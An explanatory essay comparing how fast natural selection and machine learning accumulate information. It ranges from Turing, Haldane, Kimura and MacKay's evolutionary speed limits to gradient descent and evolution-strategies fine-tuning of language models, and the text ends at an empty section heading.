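# Whether learning machines can outpace evolution, and how learning speed differs from generality

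## Evolution, learning and what "faster" means

Natural selection and machine learning both produce capable systems without anyone specifying in detail how those systems should behave. Natural selection changes the genes of a population because some variants leave more offspring than others. Machine learning changes the settings of a computer program in response to data or feedback. The comparison is about as old as computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a thinking machine through a process that he likened to evolution but expected to be faster.

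Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in a typed conversation, and he was writing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. So he suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, which he hoped would contain very little mechanism, and then educating it. He called the result a learning machine, a term that fits any system whose behaviour comes from data or feedback rather than hand-written rules. Today that mostly means neural networks.

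Nobody would get the child program right on the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be "more expeditious than evolution" for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

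Turing based his case on how the search for a good machine would go, not on faster hardware. He estimated that the parts of a 1950 computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought machines probably needed no more speed than that.

### How natural selection works

In 1978, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the theory of natural selection to three principles, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. First, individuals within a species differ. Second, some of that variation is heritable, so offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Third, different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

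Darwin used wolves as an example. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey and is less likely to starve, so it leaves more cubs, and the cubs tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. A dog breeder gets a similar effect by choosing which animals mate. In the wild, hunger, predators and disease limit which animals breed, without anyone choosing. Darwin argued that this process, repeated often enough on enough different traits, can turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye.

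Turing thought natural selection was a slow way to measure an advantage, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each offspring copies a single parent and that a variant leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% a generation. The variant takes about 700 generations to spread from one animal in a thousand to half the population, provided bad luck doesn't wipe it out while it is still rare. An experimenter with two machines and a good test can often find out which is better in an afternoon.

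Biologists have watched evolution directly in the laboratory. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve lineages of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and every day since then someone has moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings, or generations, a day. Their fitness, measured in competition with the ancestral strain, was still rising after 50,000 generations, according to an analysis that *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* revisits. Such gains can come from few genetic changes. *Proteome partitioning constraints in long-term laboratory evolution* examines one lineage whose genome, after 20,000 generations, carried 29 changes of a single DNA letter and 16 insertions or deletions. That is about one lasting change every 440 generations, and some of those changes may not have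 been useful.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer below and passes a result upward. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs that determine the network's output for each input. A typical system in 2015 already had hundreds of millions of them. To find good weights, a training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next example.

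Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, explain the adjustment with a cafeteria bill. A customer buys portions of fish, chips and ketchup every day, and the cashier states only the total. The customer wants to work out the price of each item. Say that the true prices are 150, 50 and 100, and that the customer starts by guessing 50 for everything. Today's lunch is 2 portions of fish, 5 of chips and 3 of ketchup. The guess predicts a bill of 500, the cashier asks for 850, and the error is 350. The rule is to change each price in proportion to the error and to the number of portions:

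change in price = learning rate × portions × error

With a learning rate of 1/35, the guesses rise by 20, 50 and 30, to 70, 100 and 80. The estimated total for the same lunch is now 880, so the error has fallen from 350 to 30. But the guess for chips, which was exactly right, is now twice the true price. The customer can't tell from one bill which guesses were wrong. Lunches with other mixtures gradually correct the guesses, but very slowly if the customer nearly always takes as much ketchup as chips.

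This is gradient descent on a very small scale. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the error would grow or shrink if that weight increased slightly. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with many layers, the gradient is harder to compute for weights far from the output. Backpropagation, the standard method, starts from the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, using each layer's result to compute the one below it, so a single backward pass covers every weight.

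Hinton and colleagues compare backpropagation with a method that they say "occurs to everyone who knows about evolution". This method changes one weight at random, tests the network, and keeps the change if performance improves. They call it very inefficient, because the program has to run a representative set of examples several times to decide whether to change a single weight. Changing all the weights at once is no better, since it takes many trials to detect the effect of one change through the noise of all the others. They also consider randomly changing the activity of the units instead. There are fewer units than weights, but backpropagation is still more efficient by a factor equal to the number of units.

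Turing's second reason has held up well, though not quite in the way he described. He pictured a clever experimenter who would trace the cause of a weakness and think of a remedy. Gradient descent instead calculates how each weight affects the error at every step, so nobody needs to understand what was wrong.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that training is guided and evolution is guesswork. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, but which of them spread is far from random. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank makes the likeness exact. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and most learning algorithms in one form:

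Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the traits or weights, f is the slope of performance (how much performance improves as a trait increases), M rescales the step, b covers other steady influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. For selection on a single trait, leaving out b and ξ, M is the variance of that trait in the population. Suppose the variance of leg length among wolves is 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises an animal's number of offspring by 1% of the average. If cubs inherit leg length in full, the average leg length grows by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 centimetres in a generation. If all the wolves had legs of the same length, M would be zero and the average would not change, however useful long legs were. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes the same point about an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s, which has the form of gradient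 ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent.

Frank says his law is a way of writing down change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot show whether evolution or learning is faster. It does show where to look for the difference. Both processes move up a slope, but they get that slope in different ways. In a population it comes from comparing many living variants, some of which die or fail to breed. In a network the program computes it at a single setting of the weights.

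Turing's analogy also doesn't match modern training exactly, which causes trouble in later arguments. His scheme had two loops. In the outer loop the experimenter looks for a good child machine, and in the inner loop the machine is educated. He compared only the outer loop to evolution. Today engineers do the outer search by designing networks and training methods, while gradient descent looks more like the education. But the network usually starts with random weights, so it also has to learn whatever a human child would have inherited. Some writers therefore compare training to evolution and others compare it to childhood, which leads them to very different conclusions about speed.

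### Four meanings of "faster"

"More expeditious" also doesn't specify what to count. People who compare the two processes count at least four different things, often without saying which.

- Elapsed time, from the start of the process to the result. Lenski's bacteria needed about twenty years for 50,000 generations, and humans, at 25 years a generation, would need 1.25 million. Not all of that time goes into improvement, either. Selection can hold a population where it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case that Darwin himself studied, plants that go on producing two forms of flower because the mixture helps them to cross-breed.
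- The number of trials or examples. A learner that needs few of them to reach a given skill has high sample efficiency. What counts as one trial is partly a matter of choice: a generation of bacteria is one round of selection, but each cell in the flask is also a separate test of its genes.
- Computation. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer (FLOPS, confusingly, is the number of such operations per second). Engineers can count the operations in a training run fairly well. Evolution did not run on a computer, so any figure for it is an estimate of what it would cost to imitate.
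- Information gained per step, in bits. A bit is the information that halves the number of remaining possibilities. If the cashier says only whether the customer's guess was too high or too low, the customer gains at most one bit. If the bill could be any of 1,024 equally likely amounts, hearing the exact figure is worth ten. Turing had noticed that rewards and punishments alone carry little information to a pupil.

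These come apart because people can trade one for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the first stage of training for a leading AI model at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. More chips can shorten the wait, but they do not reduce the number of examples that the model needs. (They also suggest that Turing was much too relaxed about the speed of the machines.)

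During those weeks or months of training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. A person who took in one example every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion and about 32,000 years to get through a trillion. Children talk fluently long before they could have taken in a billion examples at that rate. The machine therefore learns to use language in less time than a child does, but it needs far more examples. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, which was far too optimistic if work is counted in examples.

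His two reasons for expecting to beat evolution also concern different measures of speed. Testing an advantage more quickly reduces elapsed time. Tracing the cause of a weakness yields more information per trial, so fewer trials are needed. Neither gives reason to expect the whole process to use little computation. A claim that machines learn "a million times faster" than evolution therefore means very little without a stated measure, such as elapsed time, number of trials or computation.

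### Generality

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn to do, and it has meaning only relative to a stated set of tasks. It is separate from speed in any of the four senses, because a program might master chess overnight and be useless for anything else.

Forecasts about jobs depend on both learning speed and generality, since a job is a bundle of tasks, some of them rare or hard to describe. Learning speed determines how soon a system becomes good at the tasks its developers train it on. Generality determines how many of the other tasks it can do without separate data and training. A machine that learned any single task in a week could still leave most of an occupation to people if every new task meant collecting examples and starting again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found some of this unevenness in systems that could already do a wide variety of things.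 They did very well on some hard tasks and failed at simpler ones. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could not yet handle the range of complex work and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. The report's evidence stops at December 2025, and the field changes quickly.

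## How fast natural selection can accumulate information

For natural selection, a step is one generation, so information gained per step is measured in bits per generation. Biologists have tried to calculate an upper limit on this rate since the mid-twentieth century, and their estimates range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits. They disagree mostly about whether selection can improve many genes at the same time.

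### Counting deaths

A farmer who breeds cattle for milk can't breed them equally hard for meat, because the best milkers are rarely also the meatiest. In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used this difficulty to derive a limit on the speed of evolution. Nelson (2015) goes through the calculation in *Haldane's Dilemma*.

Take 1,000 organisms that carry one copy of each gene, and give one of them a new and better variant. The other 999 leave 1% fewer offspring than the carrier does. In the first generation, selection therefore removes about ten of them, either because they die or because they fail to breed. The same thing happens every generation until the variant has taken over, and by then the total is

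selective deaths = population size × ln(1 / starting share)

which here comes to 1,000 × 6.9, or 6,900. The size of the advantage does not appear in the formula. A variant that is twice as good removes twice as many rivals per generation, but it needs only about half as many generations.

Mammals carry two copies of each gene, so a rare variant usually sits beside an old one that can mask it, and more animals have to die before it spreads. For a variant that starts as one gene copy in 10,000, total deaths can range from about 9 to 10,000 times the population size. Haldane took 30 times as typical and assumed that selection could remove 10% of a population per generation, so replacing one variant with another takes 300 generations of selection. Two replacements can happen at once, but by his estimate each then takes twice as long.

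This rate looked far too slow. Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. That is enough for about 3,300 such replacements in the two lines together, but the two genomes differ at about 30 million single letters. The geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded that most genetic differences between species must have spread by chance, without selection. This became the neutral theory of molecular evolution.

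### From deaths to bits

Kimura had already expressed Haldane's cost as information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which measures genetic information by how unlikely a result would be without selection. If the earlier variant with one carrier in 1,000 had no effect on survival, it would have one chance in 1,000 of taking over by luck, since each of the 1,000 copies is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones. If selection makes the takeover certain, the gain is log₂(1,000), or about ten bits. Haldane's 6.9 is the same quantity calculated with the natural logarithm, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

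Information then accumulates in proportion to how much selection a population undergoes per generation. Haldane's 10% would give about 0.14 bits per generation. Kimura's own figure for the load that selection puts on a population, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits. He estimated that animals had gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, which implies roughly 350 million generations of a year and a half each.

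A different argument led to a similar number in 1995, when Robert Worden published a paper that claimed to prove a speed limit for evolution. He restates the argument in Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the original. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and after many generations all of them have blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. His limit for the whole organism is

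bits per generation ≤ log₂(offspring per pair / 2)

If a pair has four offspring and two survive to replace the parents, selection can add at most one bit of information per generation, or three bits if the pair has sixteen. All parts of the animal share this total, so the brain or the immune system alone would typically gain a small fraction of a bit per generation.

Worden argued that the limit holds for species that reproduce sexually, though he conceded that his mathematics was not rigorous. According to the 2011 review *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, however, Kimura's link between cost and information applies very generally to asexual populations but fails when there is recombination, the reshuffling of genes from two parents.

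### Why reshuffling genes helps

The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 how large the effect of recombination could be. In his simple model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose G is 100 million and every position starts out random.

1. The average animal has 50 million good positions. Individuals differ by chance, as runs of coin tosses do, and the standard deviation is √G / 2, or 5,000.
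2. The animals pair up at random and produce twice as many young as there were parents. Each child takes about half of its positions from each parent. This leaves the average unchanged, and the children vary about as much as their parents did.
3. The fitter half of the children survive. In a bell curve, the top half lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors have about 4,000 more good positions than the generation before them.
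4. The survivors pair up and the reshuffling restores most of the variation that selection has just removed. The next round therefore gains nearly as much, about 3,000 positions.

The gain per generation is a modest fraction of √G, which is 10,000 for this genome. Without reshuffling, each child is a copy of its parent apart from new mutations. In a population of 1,000, only copies of the best genome remain after about ten generations of halving, and further progress requires a useful mutation. Each halving gains one bit, so the rate is one bit per generation, the same as Worden's limit for a pair with four offspring.

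MacKay counts good positions, but a good position is not the same as a bit of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, raised this objection in 2007 in the discussion under his blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Ten positions that each have a 60% chance of being right do not hold six bits, because nobody knows which ones are right. Wei Dai, a reader, calculated that they hold only 0.29 bits in total.

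Wei Dai also devised a puzzle that illustrates this. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions about which she knows nothing. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to the first question, her expected score is 50.5. If he instead tells her whether the key has more "trues" or "falses", she can give the more common answer to every question and expect about 54. With 100 million questions, the same strategy would give her about 4,000 extra correct answers, which matches the gain in the first round of MacKay's model.

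So Yudkowsky was right about the first generation, which on a strict count adds only about half a bit, spread over the whole genome. The strict count grows with the square of the shift away from chance, so later generations add far more. After 100 generations the total is nearly 3,000 bits. After about 25,000 generations, if the population is large enough not to lose good variants by accident, practically every position is good and the total is the full 100 million bits. That averages 4,000 bits per generation, so MacKay's square root still holds as a long-run rate on the strict count.

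Haldane's reasoning seems to rule out selection on thousands of genes at once. Nelson cites an argument by the evolutionary biologist George Williams, in which selection works on 10,000 genes at once and each outdated gene lowers fitness by 1%. If a typical animal has 1,000 outdated genes, its fitness is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004% of the fitness of an animal with none. The animal with none would have to leave more than 23,000 offspring for each one the typical animal left, which no mammal could do.

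But the population doesn't contain a perfect animal. If each gene independently has a 10% chance of being outdated, the odds against an animal having no outdated genes are about 10⁴⁵⁸ to one. A typical animal would have 1,000 outdated genes, give or take about 30. An animal with 30 fewer would leave about 35% more offspring, which is not extraordinary. Selection among such animals can still push all 10,000 genes in the right direction, because each animal that fails to breed tends to remove several outdated genes at once.

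### A limit that covers both cases

One bit and √G both come from particular models. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They compare how likely each possible state of a population is with selection and how likely it would be without it. If selection makes no difference, the information is zero. If selection guarantees something that would otherwise have had one chance in 1,000, the information is ten bits, as in Kimura's calculation. Their bound is

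information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the number of individuals in the population. k is the number of parents per offspring on which selection acts, so it is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which both parents have to compete for the chance to breed. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce:

C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

The sum is over all genotypes, or genetic types, in the population. For each genotype, x is its share of the population and w is its relative fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring divided by the population's average.

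Suppose half the population reproduces, with a relative fitness of 2, and the other half has a relative fitness of 0. The first group contributes ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 and the second contributes nothing, so C is one bit. Worden's limit for this much selection would be one bit for the entire species. The new bound is N bits, or 2N with two parents. MacKay's 4,000 bits per generation is within the two-parent bound if the population has at least 2,000 members.

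The factor N appears because selection acts separately on the choice of a parent for each of the next generation's offspring. There are k × N of these choices, and selection biases each by C bits. Wei Dai had made a similar point in 2007. When half of a population is removed, specifying which half takes almost N bits rather than one, because there are nearly 2ᴺ ways to pick it.

Hledík and colleagues put human-sized numbers into the formula. They take N as 10,000, which is an effective population size (the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as it does in the real one). With k = 2 and a cost of only 0.03 bits, the limit is

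2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

A cost of 0.03 is a small amount of selection, about what results if half the population leaves 20% more offspring than average and the other half leaves 20% fewer. Over a million generations, or 25 million years at human generation lengths, 600 bits per generation would add up to 6 × 10⁸ bits. The human genome, with three billion letters at two bits each, can hold at most ten times that.

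They think this probably did not happen. Some of the selection was probably strong, and strong selection is a much less efficient source of information. The direction of selection may also have changed at times, so that later generations lost what earlier ones had gained.

An extreme case shows how inefficient strong selection is. Suppose one of 100 asexual organisms carries a useful new variant, and only that organism can breed. Its relative fitness is 100, so C is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the bound allows 100 × 6.6 = 660 bits. But raising the variant's chance of taking over from 1 in 100 to certainty is worth only 6.6 bits. The other 99% of the allowance goes into making the takeover happen in a single generation, which would be extremely unlikely by chance but leaves no trace in the genes.

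Now suppose the variant is only very slightly better than its rivals, so that its chance of taking over rises to just over one in 100. The information gained is tiny, but the cost is even smaller, so the gain comes close to the full N bits per unit of cost. One gene under such weak selection has little effect, but thousands together can change an animal a great deal. Genome-wide studies of traits such as height often find this pattern of many genes with small effects. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits because their calculations left out chance, and a slight advantage has such a low cost only when chance also affects which variant takes over.

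### Does it matter that genes interact?

Worden's 2022 postscript came out the month after this proof and deals only with MacKay. He calls the assumption that fitness is a sum of separate contributions absurd. The way a protein folds is not a sum of separate effects from each amino acid. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme works, so fitness is at the very least a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. The assumption is even worse for eyes and brains, because their parts have to fit together. He also complains that MacKay never gives a usable definition of information.

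Much of this criticism of MacKay's model is fair, but it doesn't restore the limit of about one bit. The 2022 bound doesn't assume that the effects of genes on fitness add, multiply or combine in any other particular way, because C depends only on the relative fitness of the genotypes in the population. The complaint about definitions doesn't apply to the bound either. Hledík and colleagues define information separately for populations, genotypes and physical traits, and they show that the amount in the traits can never exceed the amount in the population, so the bound also covers the visible kind of information that Worden cares about.

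Multiplicative fitness effects are not much of an obstacle to accumulating information by themselves, because a product of many factors close to one behaves much like a sum. In one simulation, each good variant multiplies fitness by 1.01, and information still builds up across a thousand genes. Accumulation becomes harder when a change that helps in one genome does harm in another.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a model in which interactions between the letters of a genome can severely limit selection. A population starts with a random genome, and selection keeps any single mutation that improves fitness until no further single change would help. Without interactions, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of its letters. If each letter's effect on fitness depends on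 every other letter, the population gets stuck almost at once. A genome of five million letters stops improving after about 17 useful mutations, which leaves roughly 299,999 of every 300,000 letters unchanged. The population has then accumulated almost no information about its environment, far less than the 2022 bound permits.

Real genomes lie between these extremes. Gene interactions are everywhere, as Peck and Waxman point out, but many traits respond to large numbers of small, roughly independent changes. So Worden has good reasons to expect evolution to accumulate information much more slowly than any theoretical limit allows, but he hasn't shown that it can't exceed one bit per generation.

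Worden's own worked example has a similar gap, because it follows only one trait. He imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and that type takes about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which comes to 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new type. That may well be true of any single type, but in a sexual population hundreds of unrelated traits can spread at the same time, and their contributions add up.

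The difference affects Worden's conclusions about people. He estimates that animal brains have gained perhaps a tenth of a bit per generation over about 100 million generations, or ten million bits in total. The human brain did most of its growing in the last two million years, which he considers too short a time to add more than a few percent to its design, so he rejects the idea that language came from one sudden genetic change. But two million years is some 80,000 generations, and at 600 bits each the 2022 bound would allow 48 million bits. Human brains may still be very close to other primates' brains in design, but the speed limit can't prove it.

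### Keeping information against mutation

A population has to keep information as well as gain it. Every generation copies its genes with some errors, and most of the errors that have any effect are harmful. If all selection goes into removing new errors, a species can be under constant selection and gain no information. How much information a genome can keep is therefore a separate question from how fast it can accumulate information, and Yudkowsky's post went wrong by using one to answer the other.

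The post began with Worden's limit, which Yudkowsky put at roughly one bit per generation for mammals. He then combined the rate of DNA copying errors, about one per 100 million letters per generation, with an old rule of population genetics, "one mutation, one death". Under this rule, a harmful mutation causes one death in the long run, however severe it is. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears with the first one, while a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a population can sustain only about one such death per surviving animal, selection can protect at most about 100 million letters. At two bits per letter, everything that matters in the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

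That would have been a striking result for anyone comparing evolution with engineering. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the discussion, thought it meant either that it should be easier than people expect for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or that 25 megabytes is enough for pretty much anything.

Other readers weren't convinced. One, commenting as Cyan, cited MacKay's paper, according to which a sexual species can sustain a far larger genome. Yudkowsky found the logic "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a short program to test it. In his simulation, pairs of parents had four children each, their genes recombined at random, and the fitter half of the children survived. Contrary to his expectation, with a 10% chance of an error at each position, selection maintained about 20 bits, while his argument allowed only ten.

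Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 individuals, 1,000 positions and a range of error rates. The amount of information that survived was proportional to 1/m², where m is the error rate per position. The original argument had predicted 1/m. When another reader switched off sexual reproduction, the amount was proportional to 1/m.

Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post not to cite his calculation. His later summary of the discussion, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, identifies the mistake. Removing a mutation may require a death, but one death can remove many mutations, since the animals that die tend to be the ones with the most mutations.

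The new rule follows from the same reasoning as MacKay's. Suppose the average animal carries M harmful mutations. By chance, individuals differ by about √M, so removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly √M. New harmful mutations arise at a rate of m × G per genome. Selection balances mutation when √M is about m × G, or M is about (m × G)². For most of the genome to stay free of harmful mutations, M must be well below G, which requires G to be well below 1/m².

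The approximation is crude but not bad. In one of Wei Dai's simulations, with 1,000 positions and an error rate of 0.5%, it predicts about 25 faulty positions, and the actual number settled at 53. For mammals, an error rate of one in 100 million gives a ceiling of 10¹⁶ positions, more than three million times the length of the human genome, so on these assumptions mutation sets no practical limit.

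However, the assumptions are generous, since mating is random and the less fit half of the population always dies. In nature, many deaths are due to chance, and an animal with fewer mutations than its neighbours may still get eaten. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but still thought that evolution probably has some limit on its speed and on complexity, partly because nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. Wei Dai replied that useful mutations may be too rare for that, which would explain the slow pace even if there were no limit on how much information selection could accumulate.

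Hledík and colleagues also studied how populations maintain information. They have no general bound for this, but in their models weak selection is again the most efficient way to do it. In the simulation with a thousand genes, a population of only 40 maintained 88 bits with about 0.001 bits of selection per generation. Selection favoured the better variant of each gene only slightly, so chance often let the worse one win. The average individual had the better variant of about two thirds of the genes, and each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit. Asexual species do much worse. However much selection they undergo, they cannot maintain more than about ln(N)/m bits, which is around a billion for 10,000 individuals with the mammalian error rate.

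Counting the letters that matter in a real genome does not establish how much information it holds. Peck and Waxman note that selection acts against changes in at least 7% of human DNA. That is nearly 200 million letters, almost twice as many as Yudkowsky's argument allowed, or about 49 megabytes at two bits per letter. But Peck and Waxman warn against this method. In their example of the population that gets stuck after 17 mutations, any change to any of the five million letters is harmful, so the method would give ten million bits, even though almost all of the sequence is random. The count can also be too low. Selection on a single gene may be too weak to detect, as it would be for many of the genes behind a trait like height, and such genes could together hold a great deal of information.

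## How fast a machine can learn from data and rewards

In natural selection, the only feedback is how many offspring each variant leaves. A machine can learn from much richer feedback. It can also learn from feedback that is just as limited, such as a pass or fail at the end of a long task, but then it needs far more attempts.

### A slope for every weight

Suppose a training program changes all d weights of a network slightly at random and measures how much the error changes. This gives the slope of the error along that one random direction. Finding the slope for every weight this way would take about d trials.

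Backpropagation computes all d slopes in one backward pass. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, points out that programmers have known how to do this for any function built from differentiable steps since the early 1980s. Computing every slope takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating the function once. For a network with 7 billion weights, backpropagation therefore gives 7 billion slopes for about the same computation as four trials.

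Both methods use the same examples, so the gradient contains no additional facts about the world. Its advantage comes from the network's formula, which specifies exactly how each weight affects the output, so the program can calculate the effect of a change without trying it. Natural selection cannot calculate effects in advance, so it can favor longer legs in wolves only after some wolves have them.

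A little geometry gives the price of searching blind. On a smooth error surface, a step of the best length along the gradient reduces the error by about

g² / 2L

where g is the steepness of the slope and L measures how sharply the surface curves. A step in a random direction benefits only from the part of the slope that happens to lie along it. Averaged over all directions, the square of that part is g²/d. The average gain is therefore d times smaller, and it takes about d random steps to do the work of one gradient step. With three cafeteria prices this is a minor nuisance, but with 7 billion weights it looks hopeless.

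Nesterov proved that for convex functions, whose surfaces are shaped like a bowl, random search usually needs at most d times as many steps as gradient methods, where d is the number of variables. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2012) studied noisy scores and found that the error after a given number of steps is larger by a factor of √d. No method limited to such scores can beat this by more than a constant factor. The penalty in steps is again d, because with noisy scores the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps.

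These results assume that the error depends on every direction in which the weights can change. If it depends on only 20 combinations of the weights, most of a random change has no effect on the error, and the penalty is about 20 instead of 7 billion.

Language models seem to be in roughly this position once they have been through pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular task. They found that it can work as well in a small number of dimensions as in the full space of weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters. (A parameter is any adjustable number in a model, and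 nearly all of them are weights.)

Malladi and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. According to their theory, the slowdown in fine-tuning depends on the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the surface curves appreciably, rather than on d. Dang, Guo and colleagues report in *FZOO* that such methods usually need tens of times more steps than ordinary training, which is far below a factor of billions. Some developers accept the extra steps to save memory, because the backward pass can raise memory use more than tenfold, to 633 gigabytes for one model with 30 billion parameters.

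### Tuning billions of weights by trial and error

Evolution strategies, a family of methods that goes back to the 1960s, apply random variation to a whole population. The program makes, say, 30 copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all on a task. It then moves the original model's weights slightly towards those of the copies that scored above average and away from those of the copies that scored below.

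Until recently, few researchers expected evolution strategies to work on large language models. Earlier projects had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of 30 on models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

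They compared the results with reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a language model from scores. Evolution strategies raised one model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Across seven models, the average gain was 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies and 21.4 with the better of the two reinforcement learning methods. In most cases, evolution strategies also matched reinforcement learning's performance with less than 20% of the evaluations.

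Reinforcement learning computes gradients, but the only information it gets about the task is the same score at the end of each attempt, and it has to work out which of the model's many words earned that score. Neither method had the correct solutions to learn from, as ordinary supervised training would. This result therefore doesn't show that learning with gradients is inferior in general.

Why are 30 copies enough for billions of weights? Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, investigated this after noticing something odd. For most of a training run on Sudoku or Countdown, practically every copy scored worse than the model it came from, and yet the model kept improving. Their explanation is that in a space with billions of dimensions, random changes all have almost exactly the same length, so they all do a similar amount of damage. The differences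 between the scores still reveal which directions are better. In simplified form, their estimate of the average improvement per step is

improvement ≈ αS − α²Q / 2N

Here α is the step size, S is the strength of the signal in the scores, Q is the total curvature of the surface, and N is the size of the population. N appears only in the second term, which is the damage from leftover noise. Once that term is small, adding more copies helps very little, and in the Sudoku tests the improvement levelled off at around 30 copies.

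With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the leftover noise still moves the model about 15,000 units (√(7 × 10⁹ / 30)) in irrelevant directions at each step for every unit in the useful one. The method works only because those irrelevant changes barely affect the model's performance.

Dailey and colleagues also tried updating the model using only the best of the 30 copies, with the change scaled down to the size of a normal step. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. An average uses information from every copy, including the failures, much as recombination lets one round of selection act on thousands of genes.

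Each run lasted 500 steps, so the program scored 15,000 copies per run. Even if each score carried 32 bits of information about the task, a whole run would have supplied only 60 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a network to read, let alone to reason about what it reads, so this kind of fine-tuning must mostly adjust abilities the model already has.

Starting from random weights is much harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576 variants. With the largest population, its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte (roughly, per letter). A comparison network trained by backpropagation, with the same number of text sequences per step, got 3.58. But the evolved model needed about 180 times as many hours of computing, and a population of 2 did far worse. The two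 networks also had different designs, and both performed poorly, since strong language models have errors below one bit per byte. So blind search can train at least a small network from scratch, given an enormous number of trials.

The same method looked better in fine-tuning. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% when fine-tuned with this method, compared with 23% when fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on the same hardware for the same time.

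*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that applying evolution strategies directly is ineffective and unstable at the scale of large language models, and proposes a modified version. Countdown is also a narrow test. Blind search can still be useful where no gradient exists. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the score depends on how a model's answer to one question relates to its answer to a separate question about the first. Standard backpropagation can't compute a gradient across the two answers, but evolution strategies need only the score.

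### What a model takes from text

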